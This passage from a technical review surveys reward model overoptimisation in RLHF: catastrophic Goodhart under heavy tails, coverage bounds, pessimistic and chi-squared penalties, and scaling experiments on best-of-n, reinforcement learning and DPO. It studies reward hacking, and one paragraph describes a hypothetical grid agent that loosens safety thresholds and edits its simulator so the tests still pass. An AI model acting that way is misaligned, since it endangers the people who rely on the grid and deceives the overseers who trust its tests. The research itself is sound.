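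Gold reward rises while it is positively correlated with proxy reward among the current policy's answers, and falls when the correlation is negative. In the normal model the covariance stays at $\mathrm{Var}(V)$ throughout training. But suppose the proxy counts reassuring sentences, and the nervous speaker would like one or two but not ten. The starting model mostly writes none or one, so the correlation is positive. After enough training every answer has several, and the correlation is negative. A test on the starting model's answers wouldn't reveal this change.

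Real errors look more like the reassurance example than like independent noise, since annotators favour features such as length or comfort that a policy can learn to provide. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes this case by splitting the reward into a true part and a spurious part. It includes an example with only two possible answers in which optimisation makes acceptable answers rarer, even though the reward looked predictive in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that some errors can also help, by making gold reward rise faster than training on the gold reward itself would.

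### Rare, very large errors

Independent errors can also do harm if a few of them are very large. Suppose that 99 scores in 100 have the small error from before, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other has an error with a standard deviation of 5. Best-of-16 still gains about 1.5 in gold reward. Best-of-1,000 gains only about 0.6, while the proxy reward rises by almost 8, because the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers usually has a large positive error.

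Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the extreme version of this problem. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$, written $\bar F(x)$, shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\frac{\bar F(x)}{e^{-sx}} \;\longrightarrow\; \infty \quad\text{as } x \text{ grows, whatever the rate } s>0$$

Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

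Their construction starts with a high threshold $t$. The new policy writes answers that score above $t$ with probability $c/t$ and otherwise behaves like the starting model. A share $c/t$ of its answers now score more than $t$, which adds about $c$ or more to the average. The KL cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

The table works this out for $c = 10$.

| Threshold $t$ | Answers above it | KL if $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$ (heavy) | KL if $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$ (light) |
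|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, gaining ten points of proxy reward takes about 10 units of KL divergence wherever we put the threshold. With a normal distribution, the KL divergence needed would grow as the threshold rose. With the heavy tail, it falls towards zero as the threshold rises. In the last row, the policy writes its usual answers 99,999 times in 100,000, and once it writes something with an extremely high score. If the gold reward is light-tailed, such a small KL divergence can hardly change its average, so users gain almost nothing. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

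The conclusion requires a heavy tail but not independence. No language reward model has a truly heavy tail, because its input length is limited, so it has finitely many possible inputs and therefore a highest score. It could still behave like a heavy-tailed model up to very high scores. The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the proxy reward and the KL divergence, which might still raise gold reward. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target.

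Developers could cap the reward, which rules out the construction. But where the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as in share trading, a cap causes errors because the reward no longer reflects the full size of the largest gains and losses. Developers could also use a stricter penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that the proxy reward stays bounded under a limit on the Rényi divergence, which counts large increases in an answer's probability more heavily than KL does. The proof assumes "sub-Weibull" tails, a class that includes some heavy-tailed distributions but not power laws like the one in the table. For KL penalties, *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees when the reward's error is limited, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves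 heavy tails to future work.

### When light tails are enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy's gold reward grows without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed, provided that the gold reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and that the gold reward has no upper limit.

The reason is easiest to see when the tails are light enough for all the averages below to be finite. Independence lets us split the average of $e^{\lambda(V+X)}$ into a product, and the error cancels:

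$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[V] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[V e^{\lambda V}\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda V}\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X}\big]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[V e^{\lambda V}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda V}\big]}$$

At a given $\lambda$, the policy achieves the same gold reward as it would with a perfect reward model. The errors only make it move further from the starting model to get there. This holds even for the mixture of small and large errors above, which makes best-of-1,000 much worse than best-of-16. The effect of the errors on gold reward therefore depends on the selection method.

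This conclusion depends on the errors being independent of gold reward. It isn't enough for them to be light-tailed and average zero at every level of gold reward, as an example from Kwa and colleagues shows. In their example, gold reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores answers perfectly when their gold reward lies outside the range from −1 to 1, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 when it lies inside. An answer with a proxy reward of 2 has an expected gold reward of 0.88, but an answer with a proxy reward of 3 has only 0.45, because most answers that score 3 are mediocre ones whose scores were raised by noise. As the required score rises further, expected gold reward approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the mediocre answers with gold reward closest to 1 need the least noise to reach a high score. Their point still holds, since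 selection can't push expected gold reward above 1.

A 2024 paper tested whether the scores of real reward models have heavy tails. It used a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

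Sampling is a weak test here. In the second row of the table, the starting model produces an answer above the threshold once in a billion attempts, so 16,000 texts would almost certainly contain none. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would require 13.35 units of KL and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart. A better search might have found something worse, though, and these 2024 tests of two small models don't show whether the result holds for current ones. The tests also measured the tail of the proxy reward, not of the error, which nobody can observe without the gold reward.

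If reward models are light-tailed, independent errors can't explain the falls in gold reward that Gao and colleagues found when they optimised against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors in those models probably depended on the gold reward, perhaps because the features that inflate a score also make an answer worse. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the two they tested.

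### Why a low average error isn't enough

A reward model can be almost perfect on the answers it will usually score and still ruin a policy trained on it. Suppose the starting model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of replying to the nervous speaker with a page of pure reassurance. That reply has a gold reward of 0, but the reward model gives it 1, the highest score. The reward model scores every other answer correctly, and those scores are all a little below 1.

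The mean squared error is then 0.0001. In a test on random pairs, the reward model could misrank only the 2 pairs in 10,000 that contain the bad answer. Best-of-16 would return that answer 0.16% of the time, and best-of-10,000 would return it 63% of the time. A policy trained with a weak enough penalty would give it almost every time, so users would lose nearly the whole range of the reward.

To bound such losses, we also need to know how far the new policy's answers differ from those on which the error was measured. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a coverage coefficient:

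$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

It equals 1 if the policy hasn't changed, and a large value means that the starting model rarely wrote the answers the new policy prefers. If $\varepsilon^2$ is the mean squared error on the starting model's answers, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average size of the error under the new policy to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big|\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{C^{\pi}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

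where $r^*$ is the gold reward. The policy that always sends the page of reassurance has a coefficient of 10,000, so the limit is $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.0001} = 1$, which is exactly how wrong the reward model is.

Huang and colleagues prove that no method of choosing answers can fully avoid this dependence. For any method, they construct a case in which it falls at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ short of some policy with a coverage coefficient of at most $C$. This happens because the method can use only the proxy reward, and nothing in the proxy shows which of its scores are wrong.

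For best-of-n, they find two opposing effects. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall from a good policy with coefficient $C$ is at most

$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term falls as $n$ grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second rises, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an answer that the reward model overrates. The paper proves that this second effect does occur in some cases and is not just a weakness of the proof. With the best choice of $n$, the guaranteed shortfall scales as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas an ideal method achieves $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, then $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ is 0.01, which is ten times as large.

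These are worst-case results, which assume that the errors fall wherever they do most harm. No adversary places the errors in a learned reward model, although optimisation does favour overrated answers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may be too pessimistic a measure. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares proxies whose errors lie in different places. If a proxy reverses the order of the best answers, the policy looks acceptable at small KL divergences, but its win rate collapses as the divergence grows. Ranking the best answers correctly is enough to guide training well, even if the proxy confuses bad answers with terrible ones.

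Developers can estimate a reward model's average error only against labels, and only on answers like those that people labelled. The small $\varepsilon$ in these theorems is therefore plausible for the starting model's answers. The coverage coefficient is much harder to keep small, because a policy has to move away from the starting model's usual answers to improve on them much.

### Scoring uncertain answers low

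If errors do most harm on answers that the labels barely cover, one remedy is to mark those answers down, an approach called pessimism. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example with four possible answers. Always choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward falls at least 0.1 short of the best possible expected gold reward, however many labels there are. The shortfall of a pessimistic method shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is now the number of labels.

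The pessimistic method first finds all the reward functions that fit the labels reasonably well. It then scores each policy using the least favourable of these functions and picks the policy with the highest score. If annotators often compared the answers a policy gives, its score is close to its estimated reward, because the plausible reward functions give it similar values. A policy that relies on rarely compared answers scores well below its estimate. Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, Zhu and colleagues measure each policy against a reference point, for which they recommend a type of answer that is common in the data.

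The guarantee requires the labels to provide enough information about the best policy's answers, though they needn't cover every bad one. This coverage condition may hold where the starting model already writes good answers fairly often. Zhu and colleagues also assume that the gold reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Real reward models learn their features during training, and Zhu and colleagues say their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network.

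They suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model serves as a practical form of pessimism. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that the KL penalty is too weak for this. In a simplified version of their example, with 1,000 labelled pairs, the possible answers are:

- A decent answer that the starting model writes half the time, with a gold reward of 0.5.
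- A worthless answer that it writes nearly all the rest of the time, with a gold reward of 0.
- Two rare answers, each with probability 1 in 2,000, of which one is excellent (1) and the other worthless (0).

There is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the labels. The reward model may then score the worthless one as excellent, because it has no data to distinguish them. If it does, the optimal KL-penalised policy with $\beta = 0.05$ gives that worthless answer 96% of the time. A larger $\beta$ prevents this, but it also makes the policy give the common worthless answer more often. Even at the best $\beta$, about 0.145, the policy gives the decent answer only 94% of the time.

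Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence. This divergence equals half of $C^\pi - 1$, so penalising it directly limits the coverage coefficient. With a chi-squared penalty and $\beta = 0.032$, the policy in the example gives the decent answer 99% of the time, despite the same mistaken reward model. The result differs because the chi-squared divergence rises far more than the KL divergence when a rare answer becomes much more likely. Raising the probability of the page of reassurance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 gives a KL divergence of 0.6 but a coverage coefficient of about 101.

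They apply the idea to direct preference optimisation by adding a term to its loss, and prove that the shortfall then depends on how well the labels cover the comparison policy, rather than every policy. The proof assumes that the language model can represent the optimal policy and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. The bound contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of the gold reward. When $R$ is 5, this factor is about 22,000. Because the bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, offsetting that factor would take hundreds of millions of times as many labels. The theorem explains why the penalty should help, but developers can't use it to work out how many labels to buy.

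*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) draws the same distinction in more recent bounds. The loss from always taking the highest-scoring answer depends on the largest error among the answers that could score highest. A pessimistic method instead subtracts a penalty that grows as coverage gets worse.

The 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues applies chi-squared pessimism to sampling. Like best-of-n, their method draws many answers and scores them, but it then picks one at random, with weights that rise linearly above a cut-off score. An overrated answer therefore isn't certain to be picked just because it scores slightly higher than the rest. For a fixed penalty, the method's guarantee doesn't get worse as more answers are drawn.

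Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic method on mathematics and science questions, where the gold reward is whether the answer is correct. The policy was Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and each method could draw up to 8,192 answers per question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n with the weakest of four reward models lowered the policy's accuracy by 5.6%. The pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the two strongest reward models, both methods raised accuracy by 12% to 13%. The comparison favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers tuned its penalty but didn't tune the sample size for best-of-n. Many of the differences on other tasks were not statistically significant.

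Pessimism based on uncertainty about labels can't correct a mistake that annotators share, such as overrating long answers. If the data contain plenty of long answers, the reward model will be wrong about them with little uncertainty, so the deduction will be small. The sampling method allows for such errors in principle, since its $\varepsilon$ measures the whole difference between the proxy and the gold reward. But the right penalty then depends on a quantity that nobody can observe. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly argues that KL penalties limit the harm a bad proxy can do but don't improve the proxy. It also points out that some recent large-scale training runs use no KL penalty, so results that assume one don't apply to them.

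### How much a proxy must convey

In the results so far, a wrong reward leads at worst to a bad answer. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that acts in the world and is capable enough to find the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They ask how much information about the gold reward the proxy must contain for that policy to be safe.

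They use two baselines. One is the best expected gold reward of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or of what people want. A robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, would fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. The other baseline, $\bar V$, is the best expected gold reward from fully optimising a reward function chosen without any knowledge of what people want. Marklund and colleagues take this to be much worse, because a capable agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. They count an outcome as catastrophic if its expected gold reward falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two baselines. To avoid catastrophe, they prove, the proxy must satisfy

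$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d\!\left(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\right)$$

Here $I$ is the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about the gold reward, and $p$ is the highest chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the worlds it might be in. The function $d$ is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coins whose chances of landing heads are its two arguments. The standard deviation of the gold reward under the second baseline is $\bar\sigma$. If the threshold is 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001, then $d$ is about 4 bits. If $p$ is also one in a million, the proxy must carry at least about 4 million bits of information about the gold reward.

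A simple case shows where the million comes from. All outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and the agent can reach the outcomes in only one group, which the designer can't identify in advance. The agent chooses the reachable outcome that the proxy scores highest. The proxy is therefore safe only if the highest-scoring outcome is safe in most of the million groups, which takes about 4 bits for each.

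Preference labels supply few bits by comparison. A full ranking of nine answers carries at most 18.5 bits, so the rankings of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts carried at most about 610,000 bits. A reward model also has information from before it sees any labels, because it starts as a language model trained on a great deal of human writing, much of it about what people value.

The theorem relies on the assumption that the gold rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one gives no information about the others. Learned reward models don't fit this assumption, because they are meant to generalise from labelled answers to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same reward. In this version, $p$ is the chance of reaching a group. They argue that this chance may be no higher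 than for a single outcome, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

That step is open to doubt because a broad group of outcomes, such as "the power grid keeps running as it does today", may be reachable in most circumstances, even though any exact sequence of events is nearly impossible to bring about. If a capable agent could reach such a group half the time, the bound in the example would fall from 4 million bits to 8 bits. The theorem is most worrying where no group of outcomes is broad, easily reached and recognisably safe. Marklund and colleagues also assume that whether an agent can reach an outcome is unrelated to how good that outcome is.

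Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. The agent is rewarded for having few outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it edits the simulator so that the code still passes. A less capable agent would have struggled to get any change accepted. Designers could forbid both tricks once they knew of them, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

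Limiting the agent's optimisation changes the result. Marklund and colleagues start from a random mixture of the best uninformed policies and penalise KL divergence from it. They prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some strength of optimisation do better than the uninformed baseline, provided that some policies in the mixture are better than others. They call this Goldilocks' law. The covariance formula explains why, since it shows that optimising any proxy that correlates positively with the gold reward raises the gold reward at first. Learned reward models probably meet that condition, because they predict people's choices better than chance. But the theorem doesn't give the right strength of optimisation for a particular proxy, or the point at which more optimisation becomes harmful.

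Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers can't locate the turning point in advance and should therefore limit how far they optimise general-purpose systems. Theirs is a position paper and doesn't prove this claim. Developers can look for the turning point during optimisation by asking people to compare answers from the current policy and checking whether the proxy still agrees with them. Marklund and colleagues similarly recommend updating the proxy while the agent acts. This works if the first sign of trouble is a bad answer in a test, but not if it is an irreversible failure of the power grid.

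## Experiments in which a large reward model stands in for people

Finding the point where more optimisation starts to do harm requires the gold reward of thousands of answers at every stage of training. The experiments below get these rewards from a gold reward model, train smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimise a policy against the smaller models.

### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as their gold reward model. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts, and they labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement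 learning, and recorded both the gold and proxy scores throughout. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

The proxy reward kept rising under both methods, while the gold reward rose at first and later fell. One prompt is a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge". Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the proxy reward from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold reward from 0.48 to −0.34.

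Overoptimisation occurred even though no label in this experiment contradicted the gold reward, so other sources of error can cause it without label noise. Noiseless labels don't show how far apart two answers are in gold reward. But best-of-n uses only the ranking of answers, and it also led to overoptimisation, so the proxies must have ranked some answers wrongly.

### Two curves and their peaks

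Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold reward then followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. A larger $a$ means a steeper climb, and a larger $b$ means an earlier fall.

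The best-of-n curve has slope $a - 2bd$, so it peaks at $d = a/2b$. The reinforcement learning curve has slope $a - b\log d - b$, so it peaks when $\log d = a/b - 1$. At that point the bracket in its formula equals $b$, so the peak height is $bd$.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $a/2b$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
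| Distance at which all the gain is gone | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |
| KL divergence there, relative to the peak | 4 times | 7.4 times |

(A caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the height of the best-of-n peak, but that is its position.)

For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the gold reward under best-of-n reaches its peak of 1.25 at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 answers. Doubling $b$ halves the peak reward and moves the peak to 12 answers. In reinforcement learning, the KL divergence at the peak depends exponentially on $a/b$. With $a = 1$, reducing $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to one of 20.

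Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, and the one for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. Sixty times as many answers raises the KL divergence only from 5.9 to 10, and $d$ by only 30%, so this was a modest extrapolation. For reinforcement learning, they had already seen the data when they chose the formula, so they could check only that a curve fitted to the early part of a run also described the later part.

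They attribute some of the shortfall in $a$ to the shrinkage caused by independent noise, which by itself never makes gold reward fall. They attribute $b$ mostly to answers unlike the training data, where the proxy may keep rewarding a feature such as length after it stops helping. This reading is reasonable, but a good fit doesn't prove it, because other errors that grow with the proxy reward could bend the curve the same way.

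Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* points out that reinforcement learning used about ten times as much KL divergence as best-of-n. A policy can drift in ways that affect neither reward but still add to the KL divergence. A safe KL limit found with best-of-n therefore can't be carried over to reinforcement learning. The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning has the larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but its gold reward reaches a higher peak.

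### What moved the peak

Larger proxies were more robust to optimization. With the data and policy fixed, both constants for best-of-n changed smoothly with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fitted every proxy, while $b$ fell as the proxy grew, so the gold reward peaked later and at a higher value.

More data helped too, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and models trained on 2,000 comparisons averaged 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684, whereas 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655, so the limit was the amount of information rather than training time. Larger proxies didn't need much less data to pass the threshold, but Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts other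 results inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to their set-up.

Policy size mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The experiments compared only these two sizes.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also reports runs with a KL penalty, which all its other runs left out. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. Its effect on gold reward was the same as that of stopping the training early. The paper cautions that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds more widely, a developer who can tell when to stop gains little from the penalty.

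### How much more labels can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues looked for one by asking what is the most gold reward any method could achieve with $M$ comparisons while keeping the KL divergence at or below $K$.

In their model there is a large stock of possible answers, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each answer a candidate with probability $p$. The starting policy picks a candidate without any knowledge of the rewards. A better policy can use the labels, and its average gain $\Delta$ over the starting policy satisfies

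$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof has two separate steps. The first uses only the limit on KL divergence. Under the starting policy, the reward of the chosen answer is unrelated to how the policy chose it, so it follows the original normal distribution. A standard inequality then limits how far a policy can raise the average of such a variable within a KL divergence of $K$:

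$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2} \quad\text{for every } t>0$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second step limits the gain using only the number of labels. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which at most $2pM$ on average are candidates for the prompt. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so choosing an unlabelled one gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best labelled candidate, and the best of about $2pM$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ on average. Both limits apply, so the gain is at most the smaller of the two.

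A developer can get close to this ceiling by first comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which reveals their complete ranking. The policy then draws a random group of these answers, small enough to stay within the KL limit, and picks the highest-ranked one. Its gain is at least a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. When both budgets are large, the ceiling is only about $\sqrt2$ times this method's gain. If the labels contain Bradley-Terry noise, the ceiling stays the same and the lower bound on the gain has the same form, with a constant that depends on the noise.

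Because of the logarithm, extra labels raise the ceiling only slowly. With $p = 1$ and no limit on KL divergence, the ceiling is $3.77\sigma$ for 600 comparisons and $5.16\sigma$ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it only about 1.37-fold. Doubling the ceiling for 600 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also conclude that the KL limit should grow in step with $\log(pM)$, since a tighter limit wastes labels and a looser one risks overoptimisation.

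The theorem explains why the gains level off, but not why gold reward falls. In the proof, the proxy for each answer is the best estimate of its gold reward that the labels allow. Such a proxy matches the gold reward on average under every policy, so further optimisation never lowers gold reward. Gold reward can fall only if the proxy is worse than this best estimate, as a trained network can easily be.

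### Testing the logarithm

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter chat model and paired them into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these. For each proxy, they measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt.

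Gold reward rose very slowly with the amount of data, $M$. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation across ten values of $M$, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. The result was much the same when exponential tilting replaced best-of-n. Exponential tilting gives the sampled answers the weights that an ideal KL-penalised policy would give them.

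Distinguishing $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$ is much harder. Over this range $\log M$ only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, so its square root is nearly linear in $\log M$. For the 0.6-billion proxy, $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation, practically as much as $\sqrt{\log M}$ did. With noiseless labels, however, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit the two larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin.

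In the noisy condition, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels. Gold reward still rose in the same slow way, although the fits were slightly worse. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, $\log M$ now fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ (95.4% against 95.1%).

This is a lot of noise. Two annotators with independent errors at that rate would agree on between 55% and 66% of pairs, depending on how the errors were spread, whereas InstructGPT's labelers agreed on about 73%. The slow rise therefore occurs with noisy labels as well as perfect ones. But the random errors fell mostly on close pairs, where they do the least harm, and they did not favour any particular feature.

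The experiment supports the shape of the curve better than it supports the theory behind it. The theory treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so labels are useful only for the answers that people compared. The test prompts were all new and none of the compared answers was a candidate for them, so the theory, taken literally, predicts no gain. The proxies' gains came entirely from generalising across prompts, which the theory represents only through the loosely defined $p$. The fitted lines also had a free starting height, so they don't test the 1.37-fold figure.

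Aouad and colleagues increased the amount of data, $M$, by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. The number of updates to the network's weights also grew, from one to 500. A developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might see a different curve.

### Labelling again as the policy moves

A developer can also collect new labels during optimisation, on the answers that the policy now gives. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new proxy for each stage and the same constants throughout, its total gain is

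$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k$$

The last term is the benefit of relabelling. It grows with every stage, but by less each time. Going from one stage to two adds $0.69\,bd$, and going from three to four adds $0.29\,bd$.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labelling and training with openly available models. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions in each round, and the proxies had 70 or 160 million parameters. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, reproducing the fall seen at OpenAI. By the fourth round, the best methods kept the gold reward positive even at high KL divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained.

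Training each new proxy on the labels from all rounds worked best. Part of that benefit must come from having more data. But a proxy trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse, so the choice of answers to label matters as well as the number of labels.

These runs don't test the formula directly, because it assumes that the policy continues from where it stopped, and in the successful runs the policy returned to its starting point every round. When Wolf and colleagues let the policy continue instead, it overoptimised in the early rounds and never recovered, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Each of their rounds ran for a fixed 6,000 steps, and the formula might do better with short stages that end before gold reward peaks.

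### The same rise and fall in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that direct preference optimisation (DPO) also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit and doesn't score new answers during training. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 human comparisons of summaries, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with other functions. Instead of a gold reward, they used the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to a reference summary.

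With all three methods, this win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Under weak penalties, most runs peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO overoptimised least. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once, while the largest did so much less. In DPO the policy also contains the reward model, and larger reward models also overoptimised less in the 2022 experiment, so this result is consistent with the finding that policy size hardly matters.

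The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape they found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The data therefore confirm the rise and fall but don't settle which formula describes it better. Unlike in their experiments, the labels here came from people and the scores from GPT-4, so label noise and differences in taste between people and GPT-4 may have contributed to the fall.

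Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers missing from the preference data. Suppose one annotator prefers the blunt answer to the nervous speaker, another prefers the warm one, and nobody has compared either with a third, nonsensical answer. If the starting model is equally likely to write the blunt and the warm answer, the DPO loss is lowest for any policy that keeps those two equally likely. A policy that writes each of them 45% of the time has the same loss as one that writes each 1% of the time and nonsense 98% of the time. The loss doesn't prevent a shift towards nonsense, although it doesn't favour one either. In a small simulation with a single preference label, all three methods moved a good deal of probability to sequences that were not in the data.

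They saw the same rise and fall when they trained a different model, Gemma2-2b, on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), earlier work found that collecting new labels during training helps these methods too, because they gain more for a given KL divergence, but they still overoptimise. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

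### A more accurate proxy can train a worse policy

Gao and colleagues suggested that two proxies with the same loss on test data would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on. Their own evidence for this was weak, and later results count against it. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, accuracy in predicting preferences had no visible relationship with the quality of the policy.

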